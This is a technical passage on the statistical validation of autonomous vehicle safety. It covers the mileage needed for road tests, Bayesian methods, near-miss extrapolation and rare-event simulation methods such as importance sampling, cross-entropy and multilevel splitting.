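Developers can measure how safely a vehicle drives without knowing how its neural networks work, by driving it, counting the crashes and comparing the rate with a human benchmark. This is difficult because serious crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, put the US death rate for 2013 at 1.09 per 100 million miles, or one death per 92 million miles, and calculated how far an ADS would have to drive to show that its rate is lower.

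### Driving without a death

The usual model is a Poisson process, in which crashes happen independently of one another at a constant average rate $\lambda$ per mile. The probability of $k$ crashes in $n$ miles is then

$$P(k)=\frac{(\lambda n)^k}{k!}\,e^{-\lambda n}$$

so the probability of none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A fleet that is no safer than the benchmark should have only a small chance of passing the test by luck. Setting that chance to 5% gives

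$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3.0}{\lambda}$$

At the human death rate, $n$ is about 275 million miles. The 95% means that a fleet at the human rate or worse would have had at least a 95% chance of one or more deaths over that distance. It does not mean that a fleet that passes is 95% likely to be safer than human drivers. The same standard requires 435 million miles if one death occurs during the test and 578 million if two occur.

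Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra (2016) notes in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would take six weeks. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to Jang (2026) in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. A fleet with the human death rate would have an 11% chance of driving that far without a death, so even a record with no deaths would fall short of the 95% standard. A company can collect this many miles only by putting many vehicles on public roads, so regulators have to decide whether to allow them before the evidence is available.

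### Measuring the rate and detecting an improvement

Any large fleet will eventually have deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculate how far it must drive to measure its death rate. After $x$ deaths, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ times the estimated rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

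To show that a fleet with rate $\lambda_A$ is safer than human drivers with rate $\lambda_H$, the required distance is

$$n=\lambda_A\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_H-\lambda_A}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of wrongly passing a fleet that is no safer than human drivers. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one, the test needs 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842 it would need 5 billion, but it would miss the improvement half the time.

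| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the human rate or better, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To detect a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A test needs proportionally fewer miles if it counts more frequent events, such as minor crashes, but the human benchmark for minor crashes is less certain because people do not report many of them. Including unreported crashes raises the human rate from 190 to an estimated 382 per 100 million miles. A fleet with 300 crashes per 100 million miles would be much worse than human drivers by the first figure and better by the second. A low rate of minor crashes also does not show that fatal crashes are rare, since the two can have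 different causes.

The size of the improvement matters even more than the type of event. Because the difference between the rates is squared in the formula, halving a small difference roughly quadruples the distance. A 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles to detect. For large improvements, the formula underestimates the distance because it uses a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when they expect more than 30 events. For an 80% improvement, it gives 177 million miles, which is less than a fleet would need even if it had no deaths. An exact Poisson calculation gives 1.8 billion miles for a 50% improvement, 580 million for 80% and 435 million for 90%.

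The safer a fleet is compared with human drivers, the fewer miles it needs to show that it is safer, because its death count over a given distance differs more from the number expected for human drivers. But measuring how much safer it is takes more miles, because deaths are rarer. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes 96 deaths, whatever the rate, and a fleet with a rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would need to drive 44 billion miles to have that many.

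The human benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock note that treating the benchmark as uncertain would lengthen the test. Regulators could shorten the test by accepting a death rate slightly above the human one. With a 10% margin, a fleet that was actually 20% better than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

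### Conservative Bayesian inference

These tests do not use what engineers know about a vehicle before its first mile. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which uses that knowledge to assign a probability to each possible death rate, and updates it with the test results. But when a test produces few deaths or none, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior and uses the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

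*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to autonomous vehicles. The assessor must state a confidence $\theta$ that the death rate is at or below an engineering goal $\varepsilon$. They must also state the lowest rate that is physically possible, which is above zero because a tyre can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect. The aim is to reach 95% confidence that the death rate is at most $p$, where $p$ is higher than $\varepsilon$.

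If the test produces no deaths, one can find the worst prior by reasoning about each part of it. The probability $\theta$ belongs to rates at or below $\varepsilon$, and a deathless test favours the lowest of these most, so the worst case puts all of it at $\varepsilon$. The remaining $1-\theta$ does the most damage just above $p$, because a deathless test takes longest to rule out an unacceptable rate that is barely unacceptable. Bayes' theorem then gives

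$$P(\text{rate}\le p \mid \text{no deaths})\ \ge\ \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

and the distance needed for 95% confidence is

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

In Zhao and colleagues' example, $p$ is the human rate of $1.09\times10^{-8}$ deaths per mile and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the classical figure, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The two methods require about the same distance when prior confidence is around 50%.

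In the favourable case, the driving raises confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers only from the prior's 90% to 95%. An assessor therefore needs good grounds for being 90% sure that a vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers before it has driven in traffic. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these grounds could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, together with the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. They concede that more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs.

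Under the same 90% prior, a single death raises the mileage their theorem requires from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior now puts the favourable probability at the lowest possible rate, because a death is least likely if the vehicle is almost perfect. The requirement is therefore sensitive to the choice of lowest rate. Zhao and colleagues set it at $10^{-15}$ per mile, but with $10^{-12}$ the requirement would be about 0.9 billion miles.

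Being conservative in one respect does not guarantee a conservative result. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one quantity, such as the average death rate, gives over-optimistic answers for another, such as the confidence that the rate is below $p$. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, similarly show that even cautious use of crude failure records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. In their illustration, a monitor that can block the planner's proposals makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. A crude log records these only as four failures, without distinguishing the two kinds.

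### Whether miles are interchangeable

All these calculations treat every mile as equally dangerous, but in Jang's data the estimated crash rate differs widely among four cities. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Waymo vehicles had 648 reported crashes over an estimated 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million miles. The estimated rate was 2.9 in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. At the overall rate, Phoenix would have had about 260 crashes, but it had 134, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

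The city rates are rough because Jang allocates mileage to cities by their share of all miles to date, which overstates the rate wherever service has recently grown. But even if a third of the miles assigned to Phoenix belonged elsewhere, its crash count would be well below the 174 expected at the common rate. The mix of cities can therefore change a fleet's average without any change in the software. At these rates, a fleet that drove 80% of its miles in Phoenix and the rest in San Francisco would have 3.7 crashes per million miles, compared with 6.2 if the shares were reversed.

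Crashes may not be independent either. If an update introduces a fault, every vehicle in the fleet receives it at once, so it may cause several crashes. Zhao and colleagues leave such correlations to future work.

### Carrying evidence over

Discarding all earlier mileage after each update or move would make serious claims impossible, but counting all of it could hide a new danger. In Zhao and colleagues' approach, how much the earlier mileage counts depends on $\varphi$, the confidence that the death rate after the change is no higher than before. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, just enough for 95% confidence under the 90% prior, and the company wants to make the same claim in City B.

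| Confidence that City B is no more dangerous | Further deathless miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence, showing that the vehicle is safe in City B takes more driving than it did in City A, because the calculation includes no direct belief about the vehicle's safety in City B. Extra driving in City A can eventually increase the distance needed in City B. After a very long distance without a death in City A, the vehicle is almost certainly very safe there, and the main remaining possibility is that it is more dangerous in City B.

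The same mathematics applies to a new software version, but high confidence is harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues point out that a long run of improving versions does not show that the latest update is an improvement. They suggest simulation before release and a library of regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on each new version. These tests may still miss a fault that appears only in situations they do not include.

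In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) handle a change of season by adding a direct belief about safety in the new conditions. In their example, an unchanged vehicle moves from winter to summer driving, and adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. They take this as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones. This ratio needs checking, partly because the paper omits the proof. With no winter evidence, the single-city formula gives 82.7% confidence after 200 summer scenarios. A valid worst case cannot be higher, yet the paper reports 84.4%.

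Jang borrows a different method from insurance. Each city's estimate is a weighted average of its own crash rate and the rate for all cities, with weight

$$Z=\frac{w}{w+K}$$

on its own record, where $w$ is the city's mileage. The constant $K$ is smaller when cities really differ and larger when each city's own figures fluctuate a lot. Here it works out at about 56 million miles. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, gets a weight of 0.46, so its estimate rises from 2.9 to 4.4 crashes per million miles. Austin, with 7 million, gets only 0.12, and its estimate falls from 10.2 to 6.1.

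To predict crash rates in cities where the fleet has not yet driven, Jang trains a neural network to measure how similar cities are in their roads, population and past crashes, and gives similar cities more influence on the prediction. When Jang left out one city at a time and predicted its crashes from the others, models that let the crash rate differ between cities did far better than one with a single rate. The learned similarity brought no further improvement, but Jang estimates that detecting one reliably would take about 12 cities. The predictions for Boston, Denver and Miami look too low. Their medians are between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, below the rate in every city observed, perhaps because they leave out the fitted effect of the current software.

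### Near misses and extreme value theory

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they could provide evidence sooner. The best-known measure of a near miss is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed (1.2 seconds for the 6 m cut-in). Engineers might count every encounter below 1.5 seconds as a conflict.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, offers a way to get from conflicts to crashes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes a common version, which fits a curve to the most severe conflicts and extends it to a time to collision of zero, where contact occurs. If $u$ is the conflict threshold and $y$ is how far an encounter falls below it, the curve is

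$$P(Y>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail dies away. The share of conflicts that end in a crash is the value at $y=u$.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet has 1,000 conflicts below 1.5 seconds in a million miles, and that $\sigma=0.3$ seconds. With $\xi=-0.1$, the predicted share of conflicts that become crashes is $0.5^{10}$, which gives about one crash per million miles. With $\xi=0$, where the curve becomes an exponential, the prediction is almost seven crashes, and with $\xi=-0.2$ it is none. If engineers had only 100 conflicts to fit, the standard error of $\xi$ would be about 0.09, so they could not rule out any of the three values.

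The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the observed near misses. This is plausible for a vehicle that regularly merges too tightly, but a curve fitted to tight merges contains no information about fatal crashes with pedestrians the vehicle fails to detect. Time to collision also leaves out severity, since a value of 1.2 seconds can describe a 1.2 m gap that closes at 1 m/s or a 24 m gap that closes at 20 m/s. A car that follows 2 m behind another at equal speed has no finite time to collision.

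Earlier research cited in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* found that using all conflicts beyond a threshold predicts crash frequency better than using only the worst conflict in each period. This does not establish that either version of the method is accurate enough for an ADS. To check accuracy, researchers must compare the predictions with actual crashes. They can record enough minor crashes fairly quickly, but for deaths they would again need hundreds of millions of miles.

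### Disengagements

A disengagement occurs when a human safety driver takes over from the automated driving system during a road test, either because the system requests it or because the driver decides to. Disengagements are far more frequent than crashes, and companies have had to report them publicly. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Such models can forecast how often drivers will take over, which helps companies plan their tests.

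Zhao and colleagues (2020) describe serious faults in using the disengagement count to measure safety. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, for instance because the ride is uncomfortable. They also overlook dangerous situations that happen to end well, so these are never counted. As the system improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so they may miss a larger share of dangerous situations. Publishing the figures also gives companies a reason to reduce disengagements rather than danger. If a company's count falls from 100 to 50 per million miles, the cause could be better software, easier routes or drivers who are more reluctant to take over.

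Developers can remove some of this noise by simulating what the vehicle would have done if the driver had not taken over, but the result then depends on the simulator. Even without noise, a downward trend describes past versions of the software. If the latest update has made the vehicle more dangerous, the forecast will not change until new failures occur.

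## Estimating crash probability with rare-event simulation

Simulation endangers nobody, so developers can use it to test a vehicle before it goes on public roads. But crashes in a realistic simulation are as rare as in real traffic, so almost every run ends without one. Rare-event simulation makes dangerous situations more frequent, then corrects the result for this change to estimate the probability of a crash in ordinary traffic.

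Let $x$ stand for everything random in one simulated run, such as gaps, speeds, weather and the decisions of other drivers. The traffic distribution gives each $x$ a probability $p(x)$, and the quantity sought is

$$\mu=\sum_x \mathbf 1[\text{crash in } x]\;p(x)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the ego vehicle crashes in scenario $x$ and 0 if it does not. This is a probability per run, so it depends on how long a run lasts as well as on $p$.

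Plain simulation, also known as Monte Carlo, draws $N$ scenarios from $p$ and divides the number of crashes by $N$. Its relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{N\mu}}$$

which is about one over the square root of the expected number of crashes. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 crashes, as it would in a road test, and if $\mu$ is one in a million, that means 100 million runs. At one second per run, a single processor would need more than three years. A simulator makes the miles cheaper but does not reduce how many of them plain counting takes.

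### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a different distribution $q$, in which crashes are common. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by $q(x)$ leaves $\mu$ unchanged and leads to a new estimator:

$$\mu=\sum_x \mathbf 1[\text{crash in } x]\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\ \approx\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[\text{crash in } x_i]\,w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

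The scenarios $x_i$ now come from $q$, and each crash has weight $w$ instead of 1. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every scenario that can end in a crash.

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 leaves a gap below 6 m, and the ego vehicle crashes in a tenth of these and in no others. A simulation of 1,000 ordinary cut-ins would include about one short gap and probably no crash. If engineers instead give half the runs a short gap, about 50 of the 1,000 runs end in a crash. Short gaps are 500 times as common in these runs as in traffic, so each crash counts as 1/500. The estimate is $(50 \times 1/500)/1{,}000$, or one in 10,000, which matches the true crash probability per cut-in.

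The savings are larger for rarer events. Let $x$ be a single variable with a standard normal distribution, for example how abruptly another car cuts in, in standard deviations from the average. The ego vehicle crashes if $x$ exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about 1.02 in a million. Plain simulation needs about 98 million runs for a relative error of 10%. Now let $q$ be a normal distribution centred at 4.75, so that half the runs end in a crash. The weights are

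$$w(x)=\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4.75)^2/2}}=e^{\,11.28-4.75x}$$

A crash at $x=4.75$ counts as about 1/79,000, and one at 5.75 counts more than a hundred times less, because such an abrupt cut-in is much rarer in traffic. The required number of runs is

$$N=\frac{1}{0.1^2}\left(\frac{\mathbb E_q\big[\mathbf 1[\text{crash}]\,w^2\big]}{\mu^2}-1\right)\approx 100\times(6.38-1)\approx 540$$

Sampling more dangerous scenarios can increase the number of runs needed. With $q$ centred at 8, almost every run ends in a crash, but the same precision takes about 94,000 runs because most real crashes have an $x$ just above 4.75, and this sampler rarely draws such values.

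The ideal $q$ generates only crashes, each in proportion to its probability in traffic. Every weight would then equal $\mu$, and one run would give the exact answer. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) notes that constructing this distribution requires already knowing $\mu$. Practical methods try to approximate it.

### The cross-entropy method

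The cross-entropy method finds a good $q$ by repeated adjustment. Engineers choose a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with any centre. They also choose a score that shows how close each run came to a crash, often the shortest time to collision. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Simulate a batch of runs, at first from the traffic distribution itself.
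2. Pick out the most dangerous share of the batch, say 10%. Once more than that share crash, use all the crashes instead.
3. Refit the parameters to make the chosen runs as likely as possible, counting each run with its weight $w$.
4. Repeat with the new distribution until it produces crashes regularly, then draw a fresh sample and apply the importance sampling estimator.

In the example, refitting moves the centre of the distribution to the weighted average of the chosen values of $x$. With large batches, the centre moves from 0 to 1.76, 3.32, 4.80 and then 4.95. The first batch need not contain a crash, because its most dangerous tenth is enough to show which direction to move the centre.

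Zhao, Lam and colleagues applied this method to cut-ins in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2017). Their traffic distribution came from 403,581 lane changes recorded by instrumented cars around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing and described each by the speed of the car that changed lanes, the gap and the time to collision. They modelled the reciprocal of the time to collision, so that the dangerous cases lie in the tail of the distribution, and used the cross-entropy method to stretch that tail. For illustration, suppose the reciprocal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 per second. The time to collision is then below one second in one cut-in in 22,000, and raising the mean to 0.5 makes that one in seven.

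One study estimated how often a modelled automated vehicle would have conflicts, crashes and injuries, and reported a speed-up of 2,000 to 20,000 times over driving on real roads. At that rate, 1,000 accelerated miles contain as many challenging cut-ins as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving. Part of this gain probably comes from leaving out the uneventful driving between cut-ins, as any simulation restricted to cut-ins would.

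O'Kelly and colleagues studied a harder case, a simulated 2 km stretch of Californian motorway with five other cars controlled by neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. The vehicle under test used either a mainly lidar-based driving network or a camera-based one. Each scenario had about 500 random variables, most of them weights in the network that controlled the other cars. With that many variables, importance weights become unstable because they are products of many ratios. Five hundred ratios of 1.02 multiply to about 20,000. The researchers therefore allowed only small departures from the traffic distribution.

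For the same number of runs, the resulting sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. That comparison excludes the runs used to find the sampler. For the lidar network, finding the sampler took 500,000 runs and the final estimate used 100,000. At the rarest threshold, with a probability of around one in 70,000, the standard error was still 45% of the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues also report a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world testing, much of it from running the simulator faster than real time.

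### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting does not require engineers to choose a family of distributions. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If $f(x)$ is the safety score, with low values dangerous, and $L_1>L_2>\dots>L_K$ are thresholds that end at the crash threshold, then

$$P(f\le L_K)=P(f\le L_1)\,P(f\le L_2\mid f\le L_1)\cdots P(f\le L_K\mid f\le L_{K-1})$$

A probability of one in a million is the product of six factors of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. Engineers simulate a batch of scenarios from the traffic distribution, keep the most dangerous tenth and use the safest score among those as the first threshold, $L_1$. They replace the discarded scenarios with copies of those they kept and change each copy slightly, perhaps with heavier rain or a slower car in front. They accept or reject each change using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard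 method, so that the new batch follows the traffic distribution among scenarios at least as dangerous as $L_1$. They repeat these steps with each new batch until the threshold reaches a crash.

If all runs in a batch were independent, 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 in total, would estimate a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10%. In practice, the method needs more runs because altered copies resemble their originals.

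*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied the method to OpenPilot, a commercial Level 2 driver-assistance system made by Comma AI. The system ran in the CARLA simulator on a motorway with five other cars, and the weather, starting positions and other drivers' behaviour varied between runs. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes some near misses. About one 10-second run in 10,000 failed, equivalent to one failure per 1,250 miles. The simulation left out the attentive driver that the real system relies on and the radar that most cars using it have, so this figure is not OpenPilot's crash rate on the road.

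Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to 10 compared with plain simulation using the same number of runs. Plain simulation was more efficient for events more common than about one in 1,000. The researchers then trained a generative network on the failures that splitting had found and used it as $q$ for importance sampling. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100 compared with plain simulation, even when they gave plain simulation as many extra runs as splitting had used.

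OpenPilot's failures in these runs fell into four groups, each combining glare or rain with a low or high speed difference between the cars. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera and the perception system correctly reported high uncertainty about the car in front. The planner made poor use of that information and accelerated into the car. Testing perception and planning separately would not have found this fault.

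### Dense reinforcement learning

A longer drive contains thousands of decisions by other drivers, and a sampler must select which of them to make more dangerous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to do this. The surrounding vehicles drive as recorded human drivers do, except that at selected moments one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre with a probability set by the network. If human drivers would cut in at that moment with probability 0.0001 and the network sets the probability to 0.01, any crash that follows is given a weight of 1/100 in the estimate.

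The training reward comes directly from the formula for the variance:

$$r(x)=-\,\mathbf 1[\text{crash in } x]\;\frac{p(x)}{q_\pi(x)}\;\frac{p(x)}{q_b(x)}$$

Here $q_\pi$ is the distribution of runs under the network being trained, and $q_b$ is the distribution under a separate, fixed policy that collects the training data. The average reward over runs from $q_b$ equals minus the mean squared weight of crashes under $q_\pi$, so a higher average means a more precise test.

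Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because almost all the training data come from moments when nothing dangerous could happen. Feng and colleagues delete those moments and connect the critical ones directly to each other, which is why the method is called "dense". In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes with the dense method but not with ordinary reinforcement learning.

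For a modelled automated vehicle on a two-lane motorway, the crash probability per 400 m run was $1.58\times10^{-7}$ in ordinary simulated traffic and $3.21\times10^{-3}$ in the trained environment before weighting. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained environment, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The speed-up at a simulated German roundabout was about 2,400 times. These counts exclude the training runs, but the trained environment also sped up testing of a second vehicle model by about 1,000 times, so developers may be able to train an environment once and reuse it for several tests.

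Feng and colleagues also checked their result against 234 million plain runs. At the stated crash rate, those runs would contain about 37 crashes, which is enough to roughly confirm the overall rate but not the rate of each type of crash.

Some testers use a formula in place of a trained network. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* builds on the naturalistic and adversarial environment, a type of test that *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) also used. For each manoeuvre another driver might make, the software multiplies its frequency in traffic by the estimated probability that it causes a crash. It then samples from a weighted average of the natural distribution and these products. If the natural distribution makes up 10% of that average, the importance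 weight of any single decision is at most 10, even for a manoeuvre that the crash estimates neglect. However, the crash estimates come from a model of human driving that stands in for the vehicle under test. If the vehicle has trouble with a manoeuvre that people handle easily, nothing in the formula makes the software choose it more often.

### Comparing the speed-ups

| Study | Probability estimated | Speed-up | Compared with |
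|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Lam and colleagues | Conflicts, crashes and injuries after cut-ins | 2,000 to 20,000 times | Miles driven on real roads |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | Dangerous events, about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ per run | 2 to 20 times as many events | Plain simulation with equally many runs |
| Norden and colleagues | Failures, about $10^{-4}$ per run | Variance 10 to 100 times lower | Plain simulation with equally many runs |
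| Feng and colleagues | Crashes, about $10^{-7}$ per run | About 2,100 times fewer runs | Plain simulation with equal precision |

The results in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because the same sampler achieves a larger speedup over plain simulation when the event is rarer. The computation plain simulation needs grows in proportion to $1/\mu$. In the one-variable example, importance sampling was 180,000 times faster than plain simulation, but only because the crash was so rare and the right place to sample was obvious.

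More recent work extends these methods to stronger driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two samplers to a commercial self-driving lorry, with noise added to its estimate of the position of a car cutting in. The samplers found failures where plain simulation found none. Earlier work had mostly tested learned samplers on simple academic planners, although OpenPilot was an exception. Finding failures is the aim of falsification, which the next section covers, and does not in itself give a failure probability.

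### Crashes the sampler never finds

The main danger of rare-event simulation is that the sampler concentrates on one way of crashing and misses another. Suppose the ego vehicle in the one-variable example also crashes when $x$ is below −4.5, because the prediction software classifies a car that drifts in so gradually as staying in its lane. This has a probability of 3.40 in a million, so the true total crash probability is 4.42 in a million.

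After 540 runs, a sampler centred at 4.75 will still give an estimate of about 1.02 in a million, with a 95% interval of roughly ±20%. This estimate is 77% too low, and nothing in the data shows the error. A run from this sampler has a chance of about $10^{-20}$ of falling below −4.5, and its weight would then be more than $10^{14}$. The estimator is still correct on average, but only because such a run, which will practically never occur, would produce an enormous overestimate. If engineers know about both kinds of crash, they can centre half the runs at 4.75 and half at −4.5. About 690 runs then estimate the total probability with a relative error of 10%.

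In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove that this kind of underestimation can go undetected, and measure it in a test with two variables and two ways to fail. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the two ways to fail. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was usually below 5%. The method did well with a mixture of two normal distributions. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Splitting is unbiased in theory, but Norden and colleagues note that the kinds of failure it discovers depend on the number of runs and on how freely the altered copies move between regions. If no run in an early batch is near the second kind of failure, later copies are unlikely to reach it.

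Driving studies show signs of this problem too. When Feng and colleagues let the network being trained collect its own data, crashes became more frequent during training but the final estimate was too low, so they used a separate policy to collect data. O'Kelly and colleagues' cross-entropy estimate was lower than the estimate from their largest plain simulation at seven of eight thresholds. At one threshold for the camera network, it was 19 per 100,000, compared with 43 from plain simulation. Chance may explain the pattern, because the thresholds share many of the same runs, but missing a type of crash would also produce it.

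A more careful confidence interval helps only partly. The usual interval relies on the variance observed in the sample, which looks reassuringly small when the sampler has missed something. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) instead develops guarantees that hold for a finite number of runs. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools it discusses, uses the largest weight $M$ that any crash can have. With 95% probability the error is at most

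$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2N}}$$

In the example with one kind of crash, $M$ is the weight at 4.75, and an interval of ±20% takes about 7,100 runs instead of 540. With the second kind of crash, the weights have no upper limit, so the inequality gives no interval. Engineers would reach this correct result only if they knew that crashes at negative $x$ were possible. If they took $M$ from the crashes they had seen, they would be misled as before.

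### Upper bounds and efficiency certificates

Arief and colleagues start from cases in which a sampler's accuracy can be proved. They say that an estimator has an efficiency certificate if

$$P\big(|\hat\mu-\mu|>\varepsilon\mu\big)\le\delta$$

with a number of runs that grows only polynomially in $\log(1/\mu)$. Plain simulation does not qualify because its cost grows in proportion to $1/\mu$.

For normally distributed variables, a sampler can qualify for the certificate by using a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point. The dominating points are roughly the most likely crashes in each direction. To list them, one finds the crash closest to the centre of the traffic distribution (with distance measured in standard deviations), draws a plane through it at right angles to the line from the centre, and sets aside everything beyond the plane. One then repeats these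 steps with the remaining crashes until none are left. In the example with two kinds of crash, the dominating points are 4.75 and −4.5.

But this requires knowing the whole set of crash scenarios, which nobody does for a learned driving system. Arief and colleagues therefore use the safe runs to calculate an upper bound on the crash probability instead. They assume that if a scenario ends in a crash, every scenario at least as extreme in all variables does too. Under this assumption, which they call orthogonal monotonicity, every scenario milder than a safe run is also safe. For example, if the ego vehicle copes when the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² on a road with 40% less grip than normal, it also copes with 5 m/s² and 30% less grip. Each safe run rules out crashes in a box of milder scenarios, so any crash must lie outside all the boxes.

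The upper bound counts regions that the sampler has never visited as dangerous until a safe run shows otherwise. In the one-variable example, suppose the assumption holds separately on each side of zero and the most extreme safe run on the negative side was at −2. Everything below −2 then counts as a possible crash, so the upper bound is at least 2.3%. A safe run at −4.2 would reduce that side's contribution to 13 in a million. The bound may be far too high, but it includes the possible risk from untested regions.

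The union of boxes has a jagged edge with a large number of dominating points, which makes sampling inefficient. The method therefore trains a neural network to separate crashes from safe runs and adjusts its decision threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the boxes. The network's danger region is then a smoother outer approximation that still contains every crash. An optimisation program finds the region's dominating points, and importance sampling estimates its probability. This last stage needs no further simulator runs, since the network decides whether each sampled scenario counts. The result has a relaxed, one-sided certificate:

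$$P\big(\hat\mu<(1-\varepsilon)\mu\big)\le\delta$$

In the two-variable test, Arief and colleagues deliberately started from the samples of the cross-entropy run that had missed one kind of failure, and their method still gave valid bounds. They also simulated a car following a human driver who makes 15 random accelerations over 60 seconds. Plain simulation produced no crashes in any setting. In one setting, the raw boxes had 5,644 dominating points and the network's region had 42. The researchers say that checking whether the crash rate is below $10^{-8}$ would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation.

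The car under test followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for speed and distance, and even this case is only close to monotonic. Learned systems can violate the assumption much more. Emergency braking may trigger when the car in front brakes very hard but not when it brakes moderately, so the milder scenario ends in a crash. Glare may blind a camera at one sun angle but not at higher or lower ones. In such cases, dangerous scenarios are classed as safe on the basis of a safe run, and the upper bound can be too low. Arief and colleagues suggest transforming the variables so that the assumption holds, but leave this for future work. Their proof also requires normally distributed variables, although they expect it to extend to mixtures of normal distributions and other distributions with thin tails.

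### Errors in the traffic distribution

A rare-event sampler estimates the crash probability for the traffic distribution it is given. That distribution comes from recordings of mostly ordinary driving, but crashes depend on its extreme tail. Norden and colleagues warn that a wrong distribution biases the estimate, however good the search is. Errors in the simulator, which a later section covers, also bias the estimate.

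The bias can be very large. If the crash threshold in the one-variable example is 4.5 instead of 4.75, the probability more than triples. A distributionally robust calculation, like the one some planners use, finds the highest crash probability among all distributions within a given distance of the model. With a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 standard deviations, that probability is about 1 in 1,300 instead of 1 in a million, because the worst distribution has slightly more probability just beyond the threshold and slightly less at fairly abrupt cut-ins. A shift this small would be very hard to rule out with recorded traffic.

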